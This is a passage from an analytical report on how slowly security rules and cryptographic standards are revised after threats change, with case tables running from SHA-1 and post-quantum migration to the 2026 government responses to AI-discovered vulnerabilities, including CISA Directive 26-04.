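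The other unfinished rule covers health care. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect electronic patient records. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to tighten it. Bourque (2026), in *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*, traces the proposal to a large increase between 2018 and 2023 in breaches affecting 500 or more people. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments and would be the first major update in more than ten years to the 23-year-old rule.

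HHS had planned to finish the Security Rule overhaul in May 2026, but has since moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The new date is only a planning estimate (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) thought the most likely outcome was a substantially revised rule in July 2027, and the second most likely was a rule combined with changes to the separate HIPAA Privacy Rule. A combined rule now looks less likely, because HHS issued Privacy Rule changes on their own in November 2026. Those changes took 5 years and 11 months from proposal to final rule (Alder, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, 2026). At that pace, the Security Rule overhaul would be finished in December 2030.

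The proposal could make later revisions unnecessary by tying two requirements to outside sources. Encryption would have to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords would have to follow "current authoritative source recommendations", so the requirements would change whenever those sources did. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health record software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that HHS never named the sources, which leaves hospitals to guess. The history of password rules supports this objection, since NIST and the card industry gave different advice on expiry. Naming a source would help only if someone kept it current, and the health-sector guidelines that the EHR Association recommends were last updated in 2023.

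### The lags compared

Each case in the table starts on the date that best fits the definition of a threat shift. "Recognition" is when the rule-maker first acknowledged the problem, so earlier warnings from other bodies, such as the US-CERT alert on POODLE, don't count.

| Case | Threat shift | Recognition | Publication | Compliance date | Months to publication | Months to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
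| Early TLS in card payments | October 2014 | February 2015 | April 2015 | June 2018 | 6 | 44 |
| Text-message login codes | December 2014 | Mid-2016 | June 2017 | June 2018, federal agencies | 30 | 42 |
| Payment-page scripts, PCI DSS 4.0 | September 2018 | August 2019 | March 2022 | March 2025 | 42 | 78 |
| Power-grid supply chain | June 2014 | July 2015 | October 2018 | October 2020 | 52 | 76 |
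| Forced password changes | October 2010 | Mid-2016 | June 2017 | July 2026, federal agencies | 80 | 189 |
| CIRCIA incident reporting | December 2020 | March 2022 | Pending in November 2026 | None yet | Over 70 | – |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Gradual, 2018 to 2023 | December 2023 | Estimated July 2027 | None yet | 43 if the July 2027 estimate holds, from December 2023 | – |
| SP 800-53, Revision 4 to 5 | None | – | September 2020 | September 2021 | 89 since last edition | 101 since last edition |
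| ISO/IEC 27001, 2013 to 2022 | None | – | October 2022 | October 2025 | 108 since last edition | 144 since last edition |

The five completed revisions that followed a threat shift were published 6 to 80 months after the shift, with a median of 42. Their compliance dates came 42 to 189 months after the shift, with a median of 76. Leaving out unfinished rules understates the typical lag, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be unfinished. Adding CIRCIA, one of the unfinished rules, raises the median lag to publication to 47 months, whatever date the White House finally approves. Only the early-TLS revision was published within Epoch AI's three-to-seven-month range for diffusion lag, and its compliance date came more than three years later.

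### When did the threat change?

The medians depend heavily on the starting dates, most of which are debatable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1999 survey by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse in which half of the respondents said they created related passwords, and two security experts publicly questioned forced password changes in 2006. For early TLS, Middlebury's *SSL broken, again, in POODLE attack* recounts that one of the researchers who found POODLE had helped describe a similar attack, BEAST, in 2011. POODLE attacked SSL 3.0, while BEAST worked against TLS 1.0, which the PCI Council also banned. The next table shows how much the lag to publication changes if each case starts at the earliest or latest defensible date.

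| Case | Earliest start | Months | Latest start | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced password changes | Survey, December 1999 | 210 | Cracking study, October 2010 | 80 |
| Text-message login codes | SS7 demonstration, December 2014 | 30 | News of thefts from German bank accounts, May 2017 | 1 |
| Early TLS | BEAST, September 2011 | 43 | POODLE, October 2014 | 6 |
| Power-grid supply chain | Havex, June 2014 | 52 | FERC's order, July 2016 | 27 |
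| Payment-page scripts | First report on the "Magecart" thefts, October 2016 | 65 | British Airways, September 2018 | 42 |
| Median | | 52 | | 27 |

A threat shift has to be a public demonstration, so some of these dates do not qualify. The 1999 survey is too early. It showed that people reused parts of their passwords, but nobody measured how easily an attacker could exploit the habit until 2010. Starting the text-message case in 2017 is too late, because a working demonstration existed before criminals used the method to steal money. The FERC order does not qualify because it is the regulator's decision, not the threat that prompted it.

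BEAST is harder to judge because, although researchers demonstrated a real attack, software makers found ways to block it without abandoning TLS 1.0. A rule-maker could reasonably have left the protocol alone in 2011. The important warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight. Researchers publish many attacks that never become practical, and a committee that rewrote its standard after each one would overburden the organisations that have to comply.

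### How far the cases can be generalised

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong or took a long time, and smooth revisions attract less attention. The table also leaves out emergency orders, which CISA can issue quickly but which do not revise a standing rule. Both the selection of cases and this omission make institutions look slower than they are.

An opposite bias makes revisions look faster than they were. The completed cases leave out threats that never led to a revision, and those have the longest lags. Nobody keeps a list of such threats, so it is impossible to say which bias is larger.

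The five completed cases are also not fully independent. The password and text-message rules are parts of the same NIST document, and the PCI Council wrote both card-payment rules. The medians therefore reflect the practices of three rule-making systems, all based in the United States.

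## Replacing cryptographic standards

The replacement of cryptographic algorithms is easier to measure than the password and payment-card cases, where the starting dates are debatable. Each published attack has a known date and a stated number of steps, NIST gives each algorithm an official status, and each retirement has a deadline.

Cryptographers say an algorithm has *n* bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so an attack that removes one bit halves the work. NIST also gives algorithms official statuses. A 2012 blog post, *NIST Security Strength Time Frames*, reproduces the definitions NIST used at the time. An algorithm is "acceptable" while nobody knows it to be insecure, and "deprecated" when organisations may use it only if they accept the risk. NIST can later disallow it. NIST treats applying protection, such as signing a new document, separately from processing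 data that is already protected, such as checking an old signature. It can therefore ban new signatures years before it stops people checking old ones.

NIST's *Strengthening Cryptographic Standards and Validation* opens its history of the agency's work with the oldest case, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine. NIST had opened a competition for a replacement the year before, and it published the winner, AES, in November 2001. It withdrew DES in May 2005, 82 months after the machine found the key. Agencies could keep encrypting with Triple DES, a stopgap, until the end of 2023.

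### SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function that reduces a file of any length to a 160-bit fingerprint. A digital signature covers only the fingerprint, so if an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one. Hashing files at random should produce a collision after about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

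In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method for finding SHA-1 collisions in about 2⁶⁹ steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ needed by brute force. Nobody ran the full attack, but SHA-1 was now known to be weaker than its users had assumed. In March 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using it for new signatures after 2010. In January 2011 NIST relaxed that deadline, as the PCI Council later did with its deadline for early TLS. NIST deprecated signing with SHA-1 but did not disallow it until after the end of 2013.

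In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first real SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same fingerprint. The work took about 2⁶³ steps, equal to some 6,500 years on one processor plus 110 years on one graphics chip. NIST's ban on new signatures had taken effect 38 months before the attack, even with the three extra years. Mathematicians had given twelve years' warning, which is more than most other kinds of security rule get.

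But the ban bound only federal agencies. Chrome and Firefox kept accepting SHA-1 certificates from public websites until early 2017. An older hash function, MD5, shows the danger of such delays. Researchers published MD5 collisions in August 2004. In 2012, investigators found that the makers of Flame, an espionage program, had used such a collision to forge a Microsoft signature, which was possible because one Microsoft service still relied on MD5.

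NIST also continued to allow SHA-1 for uses where a collision does not help an attacker. The table in the 2012 blog post still lists it for generating random numbers. In December 2022, NIST announced that it would retire SHA-1 for all purposes by 31 December 2030. That deadline is 166 months after the practical collision and 310 months after the theoretical attack.

The lag is better measured from 2005, because the attack made public that year contradicted the guidance's assumption of 80 bits of collision strength. But the 310-month lag exaggerates the danger, because the uses most threatened by collisions lost approval first.

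### The move to post-quantum algorithms

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet connections, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them quickly. Nobody has built one that large, but rule-makers have already begun replacing these algorithms.

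The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's classified systems, announced in August 2015 that it would move to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers. NIST formally called for candidates in December 2016 and finished the first three standards 92 months later, in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures.

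NIST spent most of that time letting outsiders attack the candidates. Its *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists five conferences on the project between April 2018 and April 2024, and a sixth in 2025. The wait helped expose a flaw in one candidate, SIKE. In July 2022, weeks after NIST had moved it into a fourth round of study, two researchers broke one version of it in about an hour on a single processor core.

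In 2022, the White House set 2035 as the target date for the migration. In November 2024, NIST proposed deprecating RSA with 2,048-bit keys after 2030 and disallowing all RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2035. President Trump brought the migration date forward with Executive Order 14412 of 22 June 2026. The order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), opens by citing the risk that adversaries collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. The law firm Skadden (2026) lists personal health records and trade secrets among the data at risk.

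| Announced | Who has to act | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, NIST draft | Federal agencies | Stop using RSA and elliptic curves | End of 2035 |
| June 2026, executive order | Federal agencies, for high-value assets | Post-quantum key establishment | 31 December 2030 |
| June 2026, executive order | Federal agencies, for high-value assets | Post-quantum signatures | 31 December 2031 |
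| October 2026, NSA | Buyers of new commercial national security systems | Support for quantum-resistant algorithms | From 2027 |
| October 2026, NSA | Owners of older national security systems | Phase out those that cannot support them | 2030 |

The order relies on guidance that the White House budget office has to issue, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The last two rows come from a policy on national security systems, which handle classified and military information. NSA (2026) summarised that policy on 1 October. On 27 October, NIST (2026) announced a report on migration timelines for federal agencies.

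The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether a deadline is early enough. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years the migration will take, and *z* the years until someone can break the old encryption. Data are at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*. An agency that finishes at the end of 2030 and handles records that must stay secret for ten years is relying on nobody being able to break the old algorithms before the end of 2040. Until 2026 almost everyone estimated *z* by guessing at progress in quantum computers, but progress in mathematics can also shorten it.

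### An attack on HAWK

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's researchers found the attack with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted access to in April because of its hacking skill. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model worked for about 60 hours, and the usage cost about $100,000.

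The attack roughly halved HAWK's strength in bits, which cuts the work of breaking it by far more than half. If an attack on a scheme takes 2¹²⁸ steps, for example, halving the bits leaves 2⁶⁴ steps, close to the number the SHA-1 collision needed.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could act this quickly partly because the attack was easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that it runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. On the same day as the HAWK attack, Anthropic also announced a faster attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Green thought this kind of speed-up was much harder to verify. A machine-checked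 proof helps, but a person still has to judge whether it proves the right statement.

No product depended on HAWK, so its designers had no customers to warn or equipment to replace. Green argued that because organisations were already replacing their public-key algorithms, there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking them, unless it undermined all the hard mathematical problems that such algorithms rely on at once (quoted in Willison, 2026).

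### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a set of results on these problems. Online rumours of AI breakthroughs in encryption had already led a number of cryptographers to set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). On 29 November, Otto (2026) reported the group's launch in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

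CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day that the findings were released. According to the assessment, Anthropic had shared them with several CIRG members on 16 November, so the review took up to 14 days. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind that NIST's standards use. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets larger.

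An attack whose running time grows more slowly can still be slower at the sizes people use. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ *n*)³. At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2⁵¹². The two are nearly level at *n* = 1,024, and at *n* = 4,096 the new attack is much faster, with 2¹⁷²⁸ steps against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. CIRG found that Anthropic's algorithm takes vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than earlier attacks that were already impractical. It would also need a large quantum computer.

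The result still weakens one argument for the standards, because larger keys would add less protection against quantum attacks than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expected somebody to improve the algorithm in the near future but could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers and no better attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

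CIRG advised organisations to continue the post-quantum transition, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the older algorithms. It also asked NIST to prioritise standards with different mathematical foundations. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

The lattice results were public and concerned new algorithms. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement, published by the NSA, that American AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, NSA (2026) advised owners of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto,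 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Unlike a programming error, a flaw of this kind cannot be patched, so users have to change the algorithm or at least its key size. Both companies moved their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027.

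After a briefing from the US, Britain's NCSC confirmed the same week that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. It too saw no immediate threat (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, 2026).

None of these bodies named an algorithm. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects clues from others. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove that there was an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one such curve, was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. They often apply it to any attack that beats the design strength, however impractical. Bloomingbit relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break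 RSA-2048. These clues point to elliptic curves more than to RSA, but one is an inference and the others depend on sources the public cannot check. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both were affected.

Secrecy made the official reassurance hard to evaluate. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, published on 3 December, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was a fair reading of the public evidence, but they could not see the secret findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

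Institutional lag cannot be measured properly because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. They said they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can time only the interval since 2 December. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an attack, so the findings do not yet meet the definition of a threat shift.

NIST's statement of 3 December did not clearly address these findings. Soghoian argues that the confidence NIST expressed covers only the published lattice work. But NIST also said it was reassessing its current quantum-vulnerable standards and would soon release a more aggressive timetable for retiring them. It had announced its report on migration timelines only 37 days earlier. As of 7 December, NIST had not released the new timetable.

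According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the AI companies' cryptography research. The agency had proposed that any further work involve security clearances and give it a "first look" at findings. The companies had argued the day before that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Restrictions could keep criminals from learning of an attack for a while, but they could also keep outside cryptographers from testing whether a proposed replacement has the same weakness.

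### Days to assess, years to replace

The reactions of 2026 were fast by the standards of any case measured so far.

| Finding | Made public | Reaction | Days | Effect on standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | 28 July | Designers withdrew HAWK, 29 July | 1 | One candidate fewer |
| Lattice results | 30 November | CIRG assessment, 30 November; NIST statement, 3 December | 0; 3 | None |
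| Undisclosed weaknesses | 2 December | NSA advisory, 2 December; NIST promised a new timetable, 3 December | 0; 1 | Not yet known |

The zeros are partly due to private notice, since CIRG members had two weeks with the lattice papers and the NSA knew of the undisclosed weaknesses before it announced them. Even so, a few specialists can evaluate an attack in days because they need little more than the paper, the code and some computing time. Replacing an algorithm in use takes hundreds of times longer.

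| Algorithm | Start of the count | Replacement or first restriction | Months | End of use | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Key found, July 1998 | AES, November 2001 | 40 | May 2005 | 82 |
| SHA-1, new signatures | Attack, February 2005 | March 2006 | 13 | End of 2013 | 106 |
| SHA-1, all uses | Attack, February 2005 | March 2006 | 13 | End of 2030 | 310 |
| RSA and elliptic curves, key establishment | NIST's call, December 2016 | August 2024 | 92 | End of 2030 | 168 |
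| RSA and elliptic curves, signatures | NIST's call, December 2016 | August 2024 | 92 | End of 2031 | 180 |

The RSA and elliptic-curve figures are counted from a NIST project rather than an attack, and their end dates apply only to high-value federal systems. If the December findings turn out to allow practical attacks, the count should start in 2026 instead, and those systems will have 48 months left to replace key establishment and 60 to replace signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves less than seven months. They can set such a date because they control most of their own systems. Mozilla was similarly able to drop SSL 3.0 while the PCI Council waited for merchants.

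### Cryptographic agility

Engineers can make replacing an algorithm faster by designing for cryptographic agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another without redesigning the rest of the system. Software calls a general "sign" or "encrypt" function instead of a named algorithm, and a configuration setting determines which algorithm runs. The system's owner also needs an inventory of where each algorithm is used. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that agility had become a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

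Google built a draft version of ML-KEM into Chrome before NIST finished the standard, and switched to the final version in November 2024, three months after NIST published it. TLS made this easier because a browser and a website agree on an algorithm at the start of each connection, so Chrome could offer ML-KEM without breaking sites that did not yet support it.

Chrome's version is also a hybrid, combining ML-KEM with an elliptic curve so that an attacker has to break both. CIRG recommends hybrids, and they suit a period when researchers are testing both old and new mathematics. If the rumours about elliptic curves are right, this kind of hybrid would still protect data as long as ML-KEM remains secure, but the elliptic curve would no longer be much of a backup.

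Cryptographic agility mainly shortens deployment. In the post-quantum case, it could reduce the 76 months between the 2024 standards and the end of 2030, but not the 92 months that NIST and outside cryptographers spent finding algorithms worth deploying. A system that can change algorithms still needs a replacement. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that the two main US post-quantum standards belong to the same mathematical family, lattices, and that the non-lattice backup for key exchange is unfinished. NIST chose that backup, HQC, in March 2025 and planned to publish the standard in 2027. SLH-DSA already provides a non-lattice alternative for signatures.

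Agile systems also have to remove old algorithms. If a system keeps every algorithm it has ever supported, an attacker may be able to force it back to a weak one, as in the POODLE attack. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) report that the NSA told operators in its December guidance to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites widely use.

Hardware can slow replacement even more, because many devices check the signature on their own firmware, the built-in software that starts them up, against a key and an algorithm fixed in a chip. The NSA warned that such protections "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, concluded that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Replacing the algorithm in such equipment takes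 as long as replacing the equipment itself. The NSA also advised buyers to insist on enough memory and processing power for future algorithms.

Changing the algorithm does not protect messages that an adversary has already copied. If a company switches its connections to ML-KEM in 2027, anyone who recorded its traffic in 2026 still has data encrypted with the old algorithm and can wait for an attack that breaks it.

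## How governments and regulators responded to the AI advances of 2026

Attackers often get into computers through flaws in ordinary software, without breaking any encryption. Within days of the Claude Mythos Preview announcement on 7 April 2026, governments began warning about AI that finds and exploits such flaws. About two months later, the United States ordered its civilian agencies to start fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days. The table counts days from the April announcement.

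| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | −8 | Britain's NCSC warns defenders to prepare for frontier AI |
| 15 April | 8 | The NCSC's head publishes a statement; Singapore issues an advisory |
| 23 April | 16 | New Zealand issues its first guidance on frontier AI |
| 1 May | 24 | The NCSC warns of a "patch wave" and updates its guidance on vulnerabilities |
| 2 June | 56 | President Trump signs an executive order on AI and security |
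| 10 June | 64 | CISA issues Directive 26-04 |
| 16 June | 70 | FedRAMP brings forward matching rules for cloud services |
| 18 June | 72 | New Zealand issues more detailed guidance |
| 22 June | 76 | The Five Eyes cyber agencies issue a joint statement |
| 7 July | 91 | The European Central Bank writes to large banks |
| 27 October | 203 | US agencies have two days left to fix exploited flaws in PHP |
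| 31 October | 207 | The banks' action plans are due |
| 2 December | 239 | The NSA urges faster replacement of older cryptography |
| 7 December | 244 | The deadlines in Directive 26-04 and FedRAMP's rules take effect |

The NCSC issued its first warning before the announcement, and several of the later measures were already in preparation. The day counts therefore make governments look somewhat faster than they would be if a threat surprised them.

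### Warnings and advice

Agencies can publish warnings without a vote or consultation, and the British government published several. In April it sent business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* cites an AISI finding that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. The government nevertheless recommended the same precautions as for conventional attacks, such as involving the board and obtaining Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate.

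On 15 April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wrote in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the new models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours. Eight days later, New Zealand's NCSC published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), which gives high-level advice to senior leaders and network defenders.

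On 1 May the British NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to expect a surge of urgent software updates, The Record reported in *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. If AI uncovers many old flaws at once, software makers will release many fixes at once, and every customer will have to install them before attackers can use the flaws. The NCSC issued its warning while the effect of Mythos was still disputed, and Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* treated it as an open question whether Mythos would transform the discovery of flaws or was "a load of hot air".

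The NCSC reissued its guidance on managing vulnerabilities the same day, 24 days after Anthropic's announcement. According to SQ Magazine, the main recommendations are to install updates by default, switch on automatic updates even for embedded devices, and use hot patching, which applies a fix without restarting the system. The fastest revision of a standard measured earlier, the ban on early TLS, took six months. The NCSC had an easier job because it controls its own text and nobody is obliged to follow it.

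New Zealand's NCSC gave more practical advice in its second document, *Frontier AI* (2026), than in its first. It advised organisations to assume that attackers will get in, take unnecessary systems off the internet and have a good plan for responding to incidents. It also advised those using AI to look for flaws in their own software to run it in an isolated test environment with few permissions, and warned that a hosted service may send their source code to the vendor. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces similar work with the British NCSC on how defenders can use AI, for instance to harden their systems.

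Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, said CISA's directive joined similar guidance from India and the United Kingdom, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

The broadest warning came on 22 June from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed what the industry was prepared for, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They asked leaders to reduce the number of exposed systems, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in, and prepare for incidents.

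The agencies conceded that "these actions are not new". They set no deadlines, so a company could agree with the whole statement without installing fixes any faster. But they also wrote that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months, which in effect officially recognizes the problem with standards that take years to revise.

### CISA's Directive 26-04

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. It also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could voluntarily coordinate how they find flaws and distribute fixes. The order also called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models.

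CISA issued Directive 26-04 eight days later, but it cannot have written all of it in that time. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that staff had already discussed the new deadlines with a few agencies. The directive's method also comes from an existing scheme for ranking vulnerabilities, developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Neither the order nor the directive names Mythos Preview, but CISA (2026) gave attackers' use of AI as a reason for acting.

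Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a copy of the directive, sets out four questions that determine how fast an agency must act:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalog, CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
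- Would an attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every vulnerability in the public database. Only the agency can answer the first question, because the answer depends on where the agency has installed the software.

If a vulnerability meets at least three of the four criteria, the agency has three days. The full set of deadlines below comes from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, published by CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that maintains the ranking scheme.

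| Deadline | Vulnerabilities it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for intruders | In the KEV catalog, gives total control, and is exposed, automatable or both |
| 3 days | Exposed and automatable, and either in the catalog or gives total control, but not both |
| 14 days | All others in the catalog; also those outside it that are exposed and either automatable or give total control, but not both |
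| 60 days | Not in the catalog, and either exposed with no other criterion met, or automatable but not exposed |
| Next major upgrade | Not in the catalog, not exposed and not automatable |

The check for intruders, which CISA calls forensic triage, is necessary because fixing a vulnerability doesn't remove anyone who has already used it to get in. Under CISA's recommended schedule, as described by Inside Privacy, an agency decides whether triage is needed within two hours of a vulnerability's addition to the catalog. It saves evidence and applies available fixes within the first day, analyses the evidence on the second, and writes a report on the third. The order matters because information in a computer's memory disappears when the machine is switched off.

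The deadline for fixing a flaw can change with circumstances. For example, an agency has 60 days to fix a flaw in an internal server that attackers could exploit automatically to gain total control. If CISA then learns of real attacks and adds the flaw to the catalog, the deadline drops to three days and the agency must check for intruders. An agency can gain time by disconnecting an exposed system from the internet.

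The deadline runs from when CISA lists the vulnerability or when the agency records it on one of its systems, whichever comes first. Attackers may have been using the flaw for weeks by then. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes that CISA's guidance does not cover attacks that happen before a listing or flaws that have no fix yet.

The rules are complicated enough that a specialist company got them wrong. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) told customers they had three days to fix any vulnerability in the catalog that gives an attacker total control. The CERT/CC table sets a 14-day deadline for a vulnerability that meets only those two criteria.

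Directive 26-04 replaced two earlier ones. The 2019 directive covered vulnerabilities in systems connected to the internet, and the 2021 directive created the KEV catalog. According to Tenable, the 2021 deadlines were 14 days for recent vulnerabilities and six months for older ones, regardless of where the affected system was. The new directive gives agencies at most 14 days to deal with any vulnerability in the catalog. It also requires them to act within three days on some flaws with no known exploitation, if the affected system is exposed, the attack can be automated and the flaw gives an attacker total control. This requirement makes sense if AI can produce a working exploit soon after a flaw becomes public, because agencies that waited for evidence of attacks would then act too late.

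Agencies had to update their policies immediately and their procedures within 60 days, by early August. The repair deadlines took effect after 180 days, on 7 December, and agencies also had to label every system that outsiders can reach by that date.

CISA could still demand quick repairs in the meantime. On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days to address flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

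The directive also requires CISA to use data to reassess the deadlines every fiscal year, and to keep studying whether attackers' advances justify shorter ones. CISA can therefore tighten the rules without waiting for someone to propose a new project.

### Whether agencies can meet a three-day deadline

Before issuing the directive, CISA analysed the vulnerabilities at one large civilian agency. Only 1% fell into the three-day category, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). These figures count each copy of a flaw on each machine separately. Butera argued that putting off less urgent work would free up time for more urgent work. He said CISA had chosen a deadline of three days instead of 24 hours because agencies could meet it.

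He also called the 180-day preparation period "a good runway" in The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*, and offered CISA's help with analysing possible break-ins.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA and now works at the security company runZero, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up. He expected three-day deadlines to be frequent. This is consistent with CISA's 1% figure, which measures the share of the workload, not how often emergencies occur. If an agency had 500,000 vulnerable installations, for example, 1% would be 5,000. Those might come from one widely used program that staff could update centrally, or from forty products in forty different weeks. The second case would be much harder, though the percentage would be the same.

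How much time agencies will save by deferring fixes is also uncertain. Vulnerabilities that can wait for an upgrade are neither in the catalog nor on exposed systems, so the two earlier directives set no deadline for them. Agencies will save time only to the extent that they were already fixing these flaws promptly under their own policies.

Other observers shared Beardsley's doubts. The law firm Wiley called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) found them shorter than those of most well-run companies, and noted that weekends and holidays count, so a flaw listed on a Friday evening must be fixed by Monday. IANS Research also reported that many agencies had been blocking the internet addresses CISA uses to scan them, which suggests some were not cooperating fully even with the older rules. AFCEA's *CISA Issues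 Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* mentions severe cuts to agencies' budgets and staff under the Trump administration.

Beardsley's concern seems stronger than CISA's answer to it. CISA has published figures from one large agency, but small agencies with few security staff are the most likely to struggle. Organisations in general took a median of 43 days to fix vulnerabilities in the catalog, according to a Verizon report that CISA cited. The first real evidence will come from the compliance report that CISA must send to the White House budget office and other senior officials after the deadlines have been in force for a while.

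### Cloud services and contractors

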